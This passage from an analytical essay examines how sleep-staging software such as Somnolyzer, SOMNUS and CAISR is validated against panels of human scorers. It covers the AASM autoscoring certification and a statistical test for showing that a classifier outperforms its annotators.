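Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*. They tested Somnolyzer, a commercial program, on 95 nights from three earlier studies, with panels of six, nine and twelve scorers. They compared each scorer with the consensus of the rest of the panel, and compared Somnolyzer with that same consensus each time. Six of the nine authors worked for Philips, which sells the program.

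The training data were a separate set of 588 nights, each scored by at least three of 30 experts from eight laboratories. The main results are kappas across all five stages, except in the last row.

| | Six scorers, 70 nights | Nine scorers, 15 nights | Twelve scorers, 10 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers with each other | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Somnolyzer with individual scorers | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
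| Scorers with leave-one-out consensus | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Somnolyzer with leave-one-out consensus | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Epochs on which all scorers agreed | 46% | 38% | 32% |

Somnolyzer's lead over the average scorer was statistically significant for all three panels. It agreed with the consensus more closely than any scorer did on 54 of the 95 nights (57%, although the paper's discussion gives 47%). On each of the other nights, it beat at least three scorers.

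Somnolyzer and the human scorers were compared with the same reference, so the most obvious objection to the Dreem comparison does not apply here. Somnolyzer still has the advantage of being typical. It learned from 30 experts, so we would expect its scoring to be closer to the average of a new panel than the scoring of one person with their own habits. Learning from so many experts could also have made it more accurate, but whether the result proves this is a separate mathematical question.

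de Chazal, Mazzotti and Cistulli (2022), in *Automated sleep staging algorithms*, question the reference itself. They point out that researchers assume a panel is more consistent than a single scorer, and that the field still has to test this. The table shows that scorers agree more with a panel than with each other, but not that two panels would agree. A direct test would be to divide the twelve scorers into two panels of six and compare their consensuses.

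### Deep sleep by three different standards

The overall kappas obscure a large difference in Somnolyzer's performance on N3, or deep sleep. Bakker and colleagues report its recall and precision against each panel's consensus. Dividing recall by precision gives the amount of N3 the program marked relative to the panel.

| Panel | Recall for N3 | Precision for N3 | N3 marked by Somnolyzer relative to the panel |
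|---|---|---|---|
| Six scorers | 92% | 60% | 53% more |
| Nine scorers | 83% | 81% | 2% more |
| Twelve scorers | 66% | 92% | 28% less |

So one validation study would have concluded that Somnolyzer marks far too much deep sleep, and another that it marks too little. Bakker and colleagues are probably right to attribute most of the difference to the scorers, because the program was the same each time. The scorers on the panels of six and twelve marked similar amounts of N3 on average, about 30 and 32 minutes a night, so the gap in precision isn't explained by N3 being rarer in one set. But the sleepers and the recording equipment also differed, and only a single panel scoring all 95 nights could separate these causes.

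SOMNUS shows a similar discrepancy. Dei Rossi and colleagues compared it with routine scoring at a hospital in Bern, using a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, breathing events and leg movements. For a 50-year-old woman with no breathing events or leg movements, SOMNUS marked about 23 minutes less N3 (deep sleep) and 37 minutes more N2 than the hospital's scorers. SOMNUS could be right, but if a doctor in Bern switched to it, patients would appear to get less deep sleep than before.

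Close agreement between two scorers does not show that either is near the consensus. On the panel of twelve, scorers 10 and 12 agreed best, with a kappa of 0.78, yet scorer 12's kappa with the consensus was only 0.64, the second lowest of the twelve. In each of the three sets, the scorers who agreed best worked at the same centre, as in the Sleep Revolution panel, and Bakker and colleagues suggest that they may share a bias.

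Eight of the twelve scorers came from two centres, and the other four each came from a different centre. If the two larger centres shared a scoring convention, their scorers could outvote the other four, and the resulting consensus would look like agreement among twelve independent experts.

Researchers can also train a panel to agree in advance. Kaneda, Ogaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, asked four scorers from different institutions to practise until they agreed with a lead scorer on at least 85% of epochs in each stage. The scorers reviewed their disagreements with the lead scorer and rescored some nights up to about four times. The researchers then measured human agreement on 27 nights, 25 of which the scorers had practised on.

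The program agreed with the scorers on sleep stages about as well as the scorers agreed with each other. This is harder to achieve with this panel than with one whose scorers have little in common. But practice with a lead scorer spreads that person's mistakes as well as their good habits.

### Epochs with no single right stage

Bakker and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from their data: most epochs are ambiguous, and giving each one a single stage is misleading. As they added scorers, the share of epochs on which everyone agreed fell along a smooth curve,

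unanimous epochs (%) = 98 × (number of scorers)^−0.44

which predicts that 24 scorers would agree on fewer than a quarter of all epochs.

Careless slips alone would make unanimity fall as scorers are added, even if every epoch had an obvious right answer. If each of twelve scorers made an independent slip on 5% of epochs, they would all agree on only about 54%. But if slips caused all the disagreement, unanimity would fall faster than it did. According to the formula, two scorers agree on about 72% of epochs. For independent slips to produce that figure, each scorer would have to be right about 85% of the time, and all twelve would then agree on about 14% of epochs. They actually agreed on 32%, so the disagreements must be concentrated in certain epochs, as we would expect if some are much harder than others.

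In *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging*, Vallat and Walker (2021) tested another program on the Dreem recordings. It matched the consensus on 91% of epochs in stable sleep but only 69% of those near a change of stage. Scorers also revise their own decisions. In *Staging sleep in polysomnograms* (2016), Younes, Raneri and Hanly had two technologists score 56 nights, edit their own scoring months later and edit a program's output. According to Bakker and colleagues, all six versions agreed on 66% of epochs. Most of the remaining disagreement came from what Younes and colleagues called equivocal epochs, where at least one technologist had revised an earlier choice or accepted a different stage from the program. These made up 28% of the night on average, ranging from 3% to 76% between sleepers.

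Some of those revisions will have corrected real mistakes, and people may accept a program's suggestion because it is already on the screen. Still, one technologist scoring the same epoch two ways is better evidence of ambiguity than two technologists disagreeing, because differences in training between centres can't explain it.

A hypnodensity, a term from earlier work by Stephansen and colleagues, gives each epoch a probability for every stage instead of a single stage. Anderer, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography*, describe an epoch that seven of twelve scorers labelled N2, four N1 and one wake. Its hypnodensity is 58% N2, 33% N1 and 8% wake, while the consensus records only N2. Over the whole night, the consensus for this sleeper, a 76-year-old man with sleep apnoea, contained 62 minutes of N1, although the scorers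 had marked 78 minutes on average. Majority voting tends to understate N1 because the scorers who choose it are often outvoted.

A program can produce a hypnodensity directly, because it calculates a probability for each stage before choosing one. Bakker and colleagues compared Somnolyzer's probabilities with the share of scorers who chose each stage and found an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for all three panels. For N1 alone, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.74.

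### Ambiguous signals and different habits

A hypnodensity shows how much scorers disagree but not why. An epoch may lie between two stages, or the scorers may apply different thresholds to a clear signal. Scorers' totals for the same night can differ widely, which suggests that ambiguity is not the only cause. If it were, we would expect their choices to roughly even out over the night. For the 76-year-old man, three of the twelve scorers marked no N3, while two marked more than an hour. Across all ten nights, Anderer and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in N3 for 27 of the 66 pairs of scorers.

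Another panel shows the same pattern. In *Reliability of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine Rules*, Younes, Kuna and colleagues (2018) had ten technologists from five centres score the sleep of the same 70 women. Anderer and colleagues, citing figures from that study, report that N3 ranged from 4 to 111 minutes depending on the scorer.

The claim that disputed epochs have no right answer is also least convincing for N3, because scorers could settle many of them by measuring the slow waves. If seven scorers estimate by eye and five measure, the resulting 58% reflects the scorers' methods rather than ambiguity in the sleep itself. Real ambiguity is more plausible in N1, where the rules leave more to judgement and the sleeper is often drifting between wakefulness and sleep.

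Testing whether a program matches the spread of scorers' opinions can therefore be another way of rewarding typical scoring. A program that reproduces the whole panel's votes also reproduces the panel's mix of scoring habits, and a panel with different habits would set a different target.

Matching the spread of scorers' votes is a different goal from matching the majority. Fiorillo and colleagues trained two programs, SimpleSleepNet and DeepSleepNet-Lite, on labels that kept some of the minority's votes. If five scorers chose W, W, W, N1 and N2, the training label became 80% wake, 10% N1 and 10% N2, instead of 100% wake. They then used cosine similarity to measure how well each program matched the spread of votes. It is 1 when two sets of probabilities have the same proportions and 0 when they have no stage in common. On 70 nights with six scorers, SimpleSleepNet had the higher F1-score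 against the majority, 81.6% compared with 75.9%, but DeepSleepNet-Lite was closer to the spread of votes, with a similarity of 0.84 compared with 0.82.

A program can score high on this measure without expressing any doubt. If it gives the majority's stage a probability of 100%, it still scores 0.83 on an epoch that the panel splits three to two, and 0.97 on a four-to-one split. Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalized Scorer Modeling* that on the healthy Dreem nights, all five scorers agreed on 59% of epochs, four on 23% and three on 15%. At these rates, a program that always gave the majority's stage a probability of 100% would average about 0.96, slightly above the 0.95 that SOMNUS scored on the same nights.

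Another test gives better evidence that SOMNUS identifies doubtful epochs. Dei Rossi and colleagues used the uncertainty of the program's output and the disagreement between its networks to predict where the scorers would disagree. Given one disputed and one undisputed epoch, this method would rank the disputed one as more doubtful about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Accepting any defensible stage

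If some epochs have two acceptable stages, a fair test should not penalize a scorer for choosing the less popular one. Gerardy, Kuna and colleagues, including Younes, tried such a test on 70 nights with six technologists in *An Approach for Determining the Reliability of Manual and Digital Scoring* (2023). They accepted any stage that at least two technologists had chosen, and tested each technologist against the other five.

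Under the usual majority rule, the six technologists agreed with their colleagues on an average of 80.8% of epochs. Under the new rule, the average rose to 96.1%, with individuals ranging from 89.8% to 98.5%. The program Michele Sleep Scoring reached 90.0% without editing, barely above the lowest-scoring technologist, and 92.1% after a technologist briefly edited its output. About 10% of the unedited program's labels were therefore stages that the judges did not accept, compared with about 4% for the average technologist.

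Bakker and colleagues also tested Somnolyzer under an even more lenient rule, which counted a label as correct if at least one other scorer had chosen it. The program still scored higher than the scorers, but by less. With the panel of six, the gap in kappa fell from 0.09 to 0.06 (0.96 for the program and 0.90 for the scorers), and with the panel of nine it fell from 0.06 to 0.02. Some of Somnolyzer's advantage therefore came from choosing the more popular stage when scorers were split between two.

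On this view, when an epoch has two acceptable stages, neither choice is an error, so siding with the majority doesn't make a program more accurate. A program is more accurate than a scorer only if it chooses unacceptable stages less often. It may also be more useful in other ways, such as showing a doctor which epochs are doubtful or giving the same answer every time.

The result depends on which stages count as defensible. Gerardy and colleagues justify their rule by calculating that the probability of two technologists choosing the same minority stage through random errors was below 5%. But that calculation doesn't cover errors that technologists share because they learned the same misreading, and two such technologists would be enough to make their mistake count as acceptable. The lenient rule for Somnolyzer is weaker still, because a single careless scorer can make a label count as correct,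 and a panel of twelve gives eleven people the chance to do so.

### Weighting scorers by estimated reliability

Another way to handle disagreement is to still assume one right stage but give better scorers more influence. The Dreem tie-break does this crudely. The classic method, from Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimates a table of error rates for each labeller, such as how often a particular scorer writes N2 when the true stage is N3.

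Nobody knows the true stages, so the method starts with a provisional answer, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each scorer's table. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each stage for each epoch, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The second step multiplies the evidence from all the scorers:

P(stage given all labels) ∝ P(stage) × P(label 1 given stage) × P(label 2 given stage) × …

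The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying in this way assumes that the scorers' errors are independent once the true stage is fixed. Under this assumption, if one scorer mislabels an N3 epoch, the next is no more likely to do so.

Suppose N2 and N3 are equally likely, three scorers are each right 80% of the time, and two choose N2 while one chooses N3. The odds in favour of N2 are (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) to (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4 to 1, so N2 has a probability of 80%. But if the two who chose N2 are colleagues who always make the same choice, their two labels carry only as much information as one. The odds are then even, so N2 has a probability of 50%.

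Repeating the steps can make this worse. Because the colleagues agree with each other, the method will tend to rate both as very reliable and give them still more weight. Scorers 10 and 12 on Somnolyzer's panel of twelve are a pair that could distort its estimates in this way. Later researchers have developed versions that allow for dependence between labellers, but these need some way to distinguish a shared error from a shared correct answer.

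Hoseini and colleagues used the recorded signals to weight the scorers' votes. For each of the five Dreem scorers, they trained a simple classifier to predict that person's labels from one EEG channel and chin muscle activity. They tabulated where the classifier's predictions differed from the scorer's labels, stage by stage, and based the weights on these tables. A scorer whose N3 labels follow the signals consistently has more influence on N3. The method adds the scorers' probabilities instead of multiplying them, so it does not exaggerate certainty in the same way, but it still counts two scorers with the same bias as two separate votes.

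The researchers evaluated the new labels by training classifiers to predict them. The best classifier matched the new labels on 86.1% of epochs in the healthy set, compared with 85.0% for the original Dreem consensus. In the apnoea set, the figures were 86.0% and 84.5%. Two other types of classifier also did better with the new labels.

This shows that the new labels are easier to predict, but not that they are more accurate. Labels that called every epoch N2 would be perfectly predictable. The results for N1 are slight evidence of this problem, since the best classifier's F1-score fell from 34% to 32% in the healthy set and from 14% to 7% in the apnoea set.

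The weights also depend on which signals the classifier receives. It received no eye movement signals, which scorers need to recognise stage R, so a scorer who used them well could look inconsistent. Hoseini and colleagues acknowledge that their tables do not prove that one scorer is correct and another wrong. The signals the classifier did receive add information that votes alone lack, but it learned to interpret them from the scorers' own labels. If all five scorers consistently mislabel the same pattern, it will learn the mistake from each of them and count their consistency as reliability.

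## A certification programme for sleep-scoring software

Researchers put together each of these panels for a particular study, but the AASM keeps a standing panel of experts and grades thousands of technologists against it. Since 2023 it has also tested software against expert panels. In October 2026, the program EnsoSleep became the first to earn the AASM's certificate for all four main parts of scoring. With the certificate, the AASM vouches that EnsoSleep scores about as well as people do, but not that it scores better.

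### How the AASM settles the correct answer

The AASM accredits about 2,300 sleep centres in the United States, and each must check regularly that its scorers agree with a senior sleep specialist. The AASM's *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet* specifies 200 consecutive epochs from each of three polysomnograms every quarter, which technologists score without seeing anyone else's labels. Each centre sets its own pass mark and must plan how to help anyone who falls below it. A centre can instead use the AASM's online reliability programme, which posts 200 epochs a month and grades technologists against what the AASM calls its gold standard panel.

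Three physicians and two sleep technologists sit on that panel, according to AASM's *Sleep ISR Record Selection & Scoring Process*. Each member scores the recording, then they meet to agree on the stages and events. In discussion, one member who has measured the slow waves can persuade four who judged them by eye, whereas in a vote the four would win. But members may also defer to whoever is most senior.

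In either case the panel applies the AASM's manual, so "correct" means correct under the manual. For example, a hypopnoea, which is a partial reduction in breathing, counts only if blood oxygen also falls by a set amount. The AASM's *General Instructions* to the scorers set that amount at 3% for the exams of June to August 2013 and at 4% from September. Marking a hypopnoea with a 3% fall was therefore correct in August but not in September, and thousands of scorers could change their answers together without agreeing any less.

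The same instructions acknowledge that breathing can pause while a person is drowsy but still awake, and tell scorers not to mark these pauses because the usual index counts events per hour of sleep. As a result, all the scorers can see a pause and still be correct to record no event.

The reliability programme also produced the largest study of agreement on sleep stages. More than 2,500 scorers made over 3.2 million decisions about 1,800 epochs from nine recordings. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* compared these decisions with those of the majority of scorers, not the expert panel, and found an average agreement of 82.6%. Agreement was lowest for N1 (63.0%) and N3 (67.4%), and scorers had particular trouble with transitions between stages, such as the last epoch of wakefulness before sleep.

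### From sleep stages to the whole recording

Scoring software in the United States already needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. According to AASM's *Autoscoring Certification Program*, developers tend to support their applications with their own data, which can come from small samples and routine cases. Steve Van Hout, the AASM's executive director, told Arnett of *Sleep Review* that the process also had no clear definition of acceptable performance.

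The AASM therefore launched a pilot certification in 2023, for sleep stages only, and replaced it with a fuller programme in 2026.

| | Pilot, from 2023 | Full programme, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software scores | Sleep stages | Sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and limb movements |
| Test recordings | More than 100 | More than 140 |
| Expert panel | 9 technologists and 2 physicians | 14 technologists |
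| Length of certificate | 2 years | 3 years |

The pilot's panellists each had between 12 and 39 years of scoring experience, according to the AASM's list. Three products passed the pilot. *American Academy of Sleep Medicine announces first recipient of autoscoring software certification* reports that the first was a Philips product containing Somnolyzer. That program had agreed with three research panels more closely than their average member did. EnsoSleep and SOMNOmedics' DOMINO followed, according to Sleep Review.

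The pilot left out breathing events, which doctors use to diagnose sleep apnoea. Penzel and Salanitro (2025), in *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring*, called this a serious gap. The full programme includes breathing events, although developers can still apply for a certificate in one area alone. EnsoSleep version 8.3 is certified in all four areas until October 2029 and is the only program on the AASM's current list.

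### What private test recordings protect against

The AASM tests software on recordings it does not publish. Its staff chose the pilot recordings from American sleep laboratories, aiming for variety. Under the AASM's pilot plan, the developer would hand over the software to be installed on an AASM computer, then watch by video call as it scored the recordings. The AASM would compare the output with the experts' labels only afterwards.

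This procedure prevents developers from using common ways to inflate a program's score, such as training it on the test nights, leaving out nights on which it did badly, or trying twenty versions and reporting the best. Using recordings from many laboratories also makes it harder for a program to score well by being tuned to one laboratory's equipment, an advantage that SimpleSleepNet had on the Dreem recordings.

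Keeping the recordings private does not correct errors in the labels, however. According to EnsoData's *AI Scoring FAQs*, EnsoSleep learned from more than 2.8 million sleep studies that registered technologists scored and reviewed. The company also says it trains its models on the rules established by the AASM's "gold standard" panel. The 14 certification panellists are also registered technologists and follow the same manual. The link was even closer in the pilot, because AASM's *Gold Standard Panel* lists at least three of the 11 panellists as members of the reliability programme's panel.

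The reliability panel could misread a rule, and technologists who want to pass the monthly test would then learn the misreading and apply it to their patients' recordings. Software trained on those recordings would reproduce the misreading, and the certification panel, which learned the rule in the same way, would agree with the software. Nobody has shown that this has happened with any particular rule, but the certification test could not detect it.

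In at least one documented case, software developers found an error shared across ordinary clinical labels. Cesari, Brink-Kjaer and Rechichi (2025), in *An important step toward automation of polysomnography analyses*, explain that clinics usually care whether an arousal occurred, not exactly when it began and ended. Scorers therefore mark these times carelessly, and a program trained on their marks can reproduce their errors. The developers of a program called CAISR found such biases by repeatedly checking the signals in one set of recordings, and refined the labels before training on them. Measuring agreement between scorers would not have prompted that check.

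Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. This is more of a problem than usual for EnsoSleep, because EnsoData lets each laboratory adjust the program's staging, arousal and breathing settings to local preferences, and the AASM does not state on its certification page which settings it tested.

### What "comparable to manual scoring" means

The AASM has described its standard in two ways. When it planned the pilot, it said software would have to be "equivalent or better than human scorers", and Van Hout repeated this to Arnett. In its 2023 launch announcement, the AASM instead promised accuracy "comparable to manual scoring by trained professionals", and it uses similar wording for the full programme.

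"Comparable" and "equivalent or better" are different standards. A program slightly worse than the average technologist might meet the first, but it would not meet the second unless the AASM allowed a margin. The details would show whether such a program could pass, but the AASM provides them only on request. On *Autoscoring Certification*, its page for the pilot, the AASM offered its standards to anyone who asked, and it now directs questions about them to an email address. The current certification page doesn't give a pass mark, a statistic, EnsoSleep's results, or the method for combining the labels of 14 technologists. A sleep centre reading it can't tell whether EnsoSleep passed narrowly or outperformed the whole panel.

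Whether software is certified depends heavily on which people it must be comparable to and on which measure, as a published test using the AASM's own recordings shows.

### CAISR against technicians and a crowd

*Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset* (Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of CAISR on 200 epochs from each of 57 recordings from the reliability programme. The test was separate from certification. Several of the researchers had helped to develop CAISR, which was trained on recordings of 21,764 people, including those in MESA.

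The reference was the consensus of the five-member gold standard panel. The researchers compared it with CAISR, with three experienced technicians from one university laboratory, and with a crowd. The crowd consisted of the programme's own users, mostly technicians and trainees. An average of 6,818 of them had scored each epoch, and their most common answer became the crowd's label. These are the kappas with the panel:

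| | Three technicians, average (range) | CAISR | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.69 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Arousals | 0.49 (0.43–0.54) | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Breathing events | 0.40 (0.31–0.49) | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Limb movements | 0.33 (0.12–0.57) | 0.11 | 0.86 |

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that CAISR performed as well as experienced technicians on all four tasks, but did not reach the agreement between panel and crowd. CAISR clearly did match the technicians on sleep stages. On arousals and breathing events it scored below the technicians' average but above the lowest of the three, and on limb movements it scored slightly below even the lowest. Whether CAISR is "comparable" to technicians therefore depends on whether it has to match the average technician or only the lowest-scoring one.

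The choice of measure matters as much. CAISR's raw agreement with the panel was lower than all three technicians' on arousals (87.8%, compared with 90.1% to 92.2%), breathing events and limb movements. But arousals are rare, so a scorer who never marked one would agree with the panel on 91.6% of epochs, more than CAISR and two of the technicians. A scorer who never marked a breathing event or limb movement would also beat CAISR on those, with 89.3% and 96.3% agreement. The AASM's accreditation rules nevertheless have centres report their scorers' agreement as a simple percentage. If the certification used the same measure for arousals, software could get a high score without marking any.

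Tripathi and colleagues also warn that the recordings in the reliability programme are unusually clean. Ordinary clinical recordings have loose sensors and other faults, so CAISR may do worse on them.

### What 6,818 votes can remove

The crowd's lead over CAISR doesn't mean that the crowd's members were individually better scorers. The researchers had only the crowd's most common answer for each epoch, so they compared the result of a vote with the work of individuals. The individual scorers in the 2013 study agreed with their majority on 82.6% of epochs, and CAISR agreed with the panel on 82.1%. The recordings and reference were different in the two comparisons, but these figures give no reason to think a typical crowd member would have beaten CAISR on sleep stages.

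Voting helps because scorers' random errors rarely coincide. Suppose an epoch could be N2 or N3, and 55% of all trained scorers would choose N2. If five scorers vote independently, N2 wins only 59% of the time, so the result is largely luck. With 6,818 scorers, the share choosing N2 will nearly always be within about one percentage point of 55%, so N2 is almost certain to win.

The crowd has therefore found the most popular answer among trained scorers. If N2 is correct, the crowd is much more reliable than a panel of five. But if the epoch is N3 by measurement, and most scorers choose N2 because they learned to judge slow waves by eye, adding voters makes their shared error more likely to win. A panel of five would still choose N3 41% of the time, by luck, while the crowd would almost never choose it.

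The agreement between panel and crowd answers de Chazal, Mazzotti and Cistulli's question of whether panels are more consistent than single scorers. The panel and the crowd gave the same sleep stage to 93.5% of epochs, a higher rate than any of the three technicians reached with the panel. Tripathi and colleagues attribute this to the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that pooled answers can be more accurate than any individual's. That is a reasonable explanation for the random errors, but the panel and the crowd are not independent. The AASM regularly grades the people in the crowd against this panel, and the programme trains them to agree with it.

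The results for limb movements suggest how much a common rulebook contributes to agreement. The AASM tells scorers to ignore leg movements that accompany a breathing event, but the three technicians normally follow rules that count them. The researchers asked them to use the AASM's rules for the study but concede that some habit was bound to remain. The technicians' average kappa with the panel was 0.33, while the crowd, which was taking the AASM's test under the AASM's instructions, reached 0.86. Neither rule is wrong, and the technicians might have looked like the better scorers if the panel had followed their usual rules.

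### What the certificate warrants

A certificate from the AASM is good evidence that software can stand in for a scorer. Someone other than the developer tested the software on recordings the developer had not seen, and found its labels about as acceptable as a technologist's. A centre that can't hire enough technologists may not need to know anything more.

The AASM would have to know who was right when the program and the panel disagreed to say that the program is more accurate than technologists, but the certification test counts every such disagreement against the program. The claim that the program can substitute for a technologist is easier to support because it requires only that the program differ from the panel about as much as a person does.

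Technologists have different habits, so their errors partly cancel out across many clinics. But a program that replaces them and marks too few arousals will do so in every clinic that uses it with the same settings, even if its kappa equals the average technologist's. The AASM could reveal such errors without releasing any recordings by publishing how far a certified program's counts of arousals and breathing events, and its minutes of each sleep stage, are above or below the panel's.

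Local differences in scoring can also make it harder to replace human scorers with software. Penzel and Salanitro discuss a study at a single sleep centre where two experienced scorers agreed with each other about as well as scorers usually do, but the software agreed with them less than expected. They suggest that the programs may have learned scoring conventions used elsewhere, and recommend using software to assist experts until researchers have linked its scoring to diagnoses and patients' outcomes.

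Van Hout told Arnett that the AASM may need to raise its pass mark as software improves. At first, a higher mark would exclude programs that make more mistakes. But if the panel is wrong on 5% of epochs, a program that applied the manual perfectly would agree with the panel on only 95%, and a program could score higher only by copying some of the panel's mistakes.

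## A mathematical test for classifiers that may outperform their annotators

The AASM's certificate does not establish that a program is more accurate than technologists. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to test that stronger claim without knowing the correct answers. It uses only rates of agreement to calculate two bounds. The first is an upper bound on the average annotator's true accuracy, based on how often annotators agree with each other. The second is a lower bound on the program's true accuracy, based on how often it agrees with the annotators' consensus. If the program's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the program is more accurate than the average annotator.

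The ceiling and the floor each depend on an assumption about how mistakes are distributed. The ceiling's assumption usually holds, but the floor's can fail when a program has learned its annotators' shared errors, which is the most important case for programs trained on human labels.

### The ceiling for people

Two annotators agree on an item whenever both are correct, and sometimes also when both make the same mistake. Their agreement therefore can't be lower than the share of items on which both are correct. If their mistakes were independent, that share would be one annotator's accuracy multiplied by the other's. Xu and colleagues assume that it is at least this high, because an annotator is at least as likely to be correct on items that a colleague got right as on items in general. So

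agreement between A and B ≥ accuracy of A × accuracy of B

Averaged over all pairs of annotators, the right-hand side becomes the square of their average accuracy. Taking the square root gives the ceiling:

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

If annotators agree with each other on 81% of items, for example, their average accuracy can't be above 90%.

The assumption is reasonable because some items are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. It could fail if annotators had complementary skills. Suppose one scorer labelled every arousal correctly in men and wrongly in women, and another did the reverse. Each could be right half the time, but they would never agree, so the ceiling would be zero. Shared errors, by contrast, increase agreement and so raise the ceiling, which only makes the test harder to pass.

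The averaging is exact only if each annotator is also paired with themselves, at 100% agreement. With three annotators, these self-pairs are a third of the total and raise the ceiling substantially. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate an approximate ceiling without self-pairs, and prove that the two versions converge as the number of annotators grows. The approximate ceiling is safe if the annotators are equally accurate, but it can be too low if they are not. For example, if there are two possible labels and two annotators, one always correct and the other correct half the time, they agree on 50% of items. The approximate ceiling is then 71%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%. The strict ceiling, which includes self-pairs, is 87%.

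### The floor for the program

The floor is the program's agreement with the consensus. Most benchmarks already report this figure as the program's accuracy, so Xu and colleagues treat the usual accuracy score as a minimum.

To see when that is justified, consider the items on which the consensus is correct. On these, a program that agrees with the consensus is also correct, so they add the same amount to its agreement and to its true accuracy. The two figures can differ only because of items on which the consensus is wrong:

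true accuracy − agreement with consensus = share of items where the program corrects the consensus − share where it repeats the consensus's mistake

The floor therefore holds if the program corrects at least as many of the consensus's mistakes as it repeats. Xu and colleagues assume that when the consensus is wrong, the program is at least as likely to choose the correct label as any particular wrong one. For their proof to work, this must be true of the wrong label the consensus chose.

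Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) call this assumption "rather mild" in the conference version of the paper, published two years later, because even random guessing satisfies it. When the consensus is wrong, a program that guesses among five sleep stages will choose the correct stage 20% of the time and the consensus's stage 20% of the time. But a program that learned from human labels, unlike one that guesses, may tend to make human mistakes. Even if it is well trained, it could then repeat the consensus's mistakes much more often than it corrects them, which would violate the assumption.

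### Counting colours and shapes

Xu and colleagues first tried the test on two tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images for each task, with 20 to 40 objects per image. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, chose the most common of three colours or the most common of five shapes. One image had 15 blue objects, 14 red and 11 yellow, so the correct answer was blue.

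The average worker correctly labelled 83.6% of the colour images and 54.2% of the shape images. Xu and colleagues (2023) also report an average kappa between two workers of 0.60 for colours and only 0.24 for shapes. The ceiling's assumption held for both tasks. When one worker labelled an image correctly, another did so 85.0% of the time for colours and 58.6% for shapes, slightly more often than on images in general.

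The programs were two versions of an image-recognition network that found the objects and counted them. The researchers trained the stronger version on 512 images and the weaker one on 128. Both corrected the consensus every time it was wrong about a colour. When the consensus was wrong about a shape, the stronger version was correct 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These percentages match 17 and 11 out of 19, so they probably come from only 19 images.

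The floor was always below the program's true accuracy, and the ceiling was always above the workers'. Both moved closer to the true figures as the researchers included more annotators. The stronger program passed the test with more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes. The weaker colour program was only slightly better than the workers, and the test could not clearly separate them.

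This confirms that the test can work, but the programs had an advantage that sleep-scoring software lacks. They learned to detect objects in computer-generated images without training on the workers' answers, so they could not learn the workers' mistakes. A harder trial would be to train a program on the workers' labels and check whether the floor still holds.

### Results on two language benchmarks

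The researchers then applied the test to published results on two language tasks that have no separate set of correct answers. One task, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), is to judge how positive or negative a text is, using either two or five labels. The other, from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best models in the comparison are from 2020 and long outdated, but the results still show how strict the test is.

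| | SST, five labels | SST, two labels | SNLI, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 2,210 | 1,821 | 10,000 |
| Annotators per item | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Approximate ceiling for annotators | 66.0% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Strict ceiling for annotators | 79.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Floor for the best model | 59.1% | 97.1% | 91.9% |

The best models passed on two-label SST and on SNLI, even with the strict ceiling. Two earlier models, BERT-large on two-label SST and OpenAI's first GPT model on SNLI, passed only with the approximate ceiling.

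No model passed on SST with five labels. Two annotators agreed on only about 44% of these items, a figure obtained by squaring the approximate ceiling. The best model agreed with the consensus on 59% and still failed, so the test is much stricter than the usual comparison between a program's agreement with people and their agreement with each other. Xu and colleagues also recommend having more annotators than labels, and this set had fewer.

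A program can also pass by luck if the test set is small. To allow for this, the researchers use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For a share measured on N independent items, the probability that it is too high by at least t is no more than

exp(−2Nt²)

and the same limit applies to its being too low. They divide the gap between floor and ceiling into an allowance for error in each, work out the two probabilities and subtract both from 1. The result is a confidence score. For SemBERT, the best model on SNLI, it was above 0.999. For StructBERT, the best on two-label SST, it was between 0.47 and 0.62, depending on how they divided the gap, mainly because the test set was smaller.

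These scores are less reassuring than they look, because Xu and colleagues calculated them with the approximate ceiling. With the strict ceiling, the same formula gives SemBERT a confidence of only about 0.58 to 0.71.

The confidence scores are also calculated as if both assumptions were true. SemBERT's floor is four percentage points above the approximate ceiling, which is 400 of the 10,000 items. If SemBERT repeated 400 more of the consensus's mistakes than it corrected, its true accuracy would be no higher than that ceiling, but its confidence score would still be above 0.999.

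A later position paper, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), argues that popular benchmarks have serious limitations that make comparisons between language models and people unfair. This objection would remain even if both of Xu and colleagues' assumptions held, because their test can only establish whether a model is more accurate than people on the benchmark's own questions.

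### Somnolyzer falls just short

The sleep-staging program Somnolyzer agreed with panels of scorers better than their average member did, so it is a natural candidate for the test. Its first panel had six scorers and 70 nights. The average kappa between two scorers was 0.62, but the test needs raw agreement. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

raw agreement = kappa × (1 − chance agreement) + chance agreement

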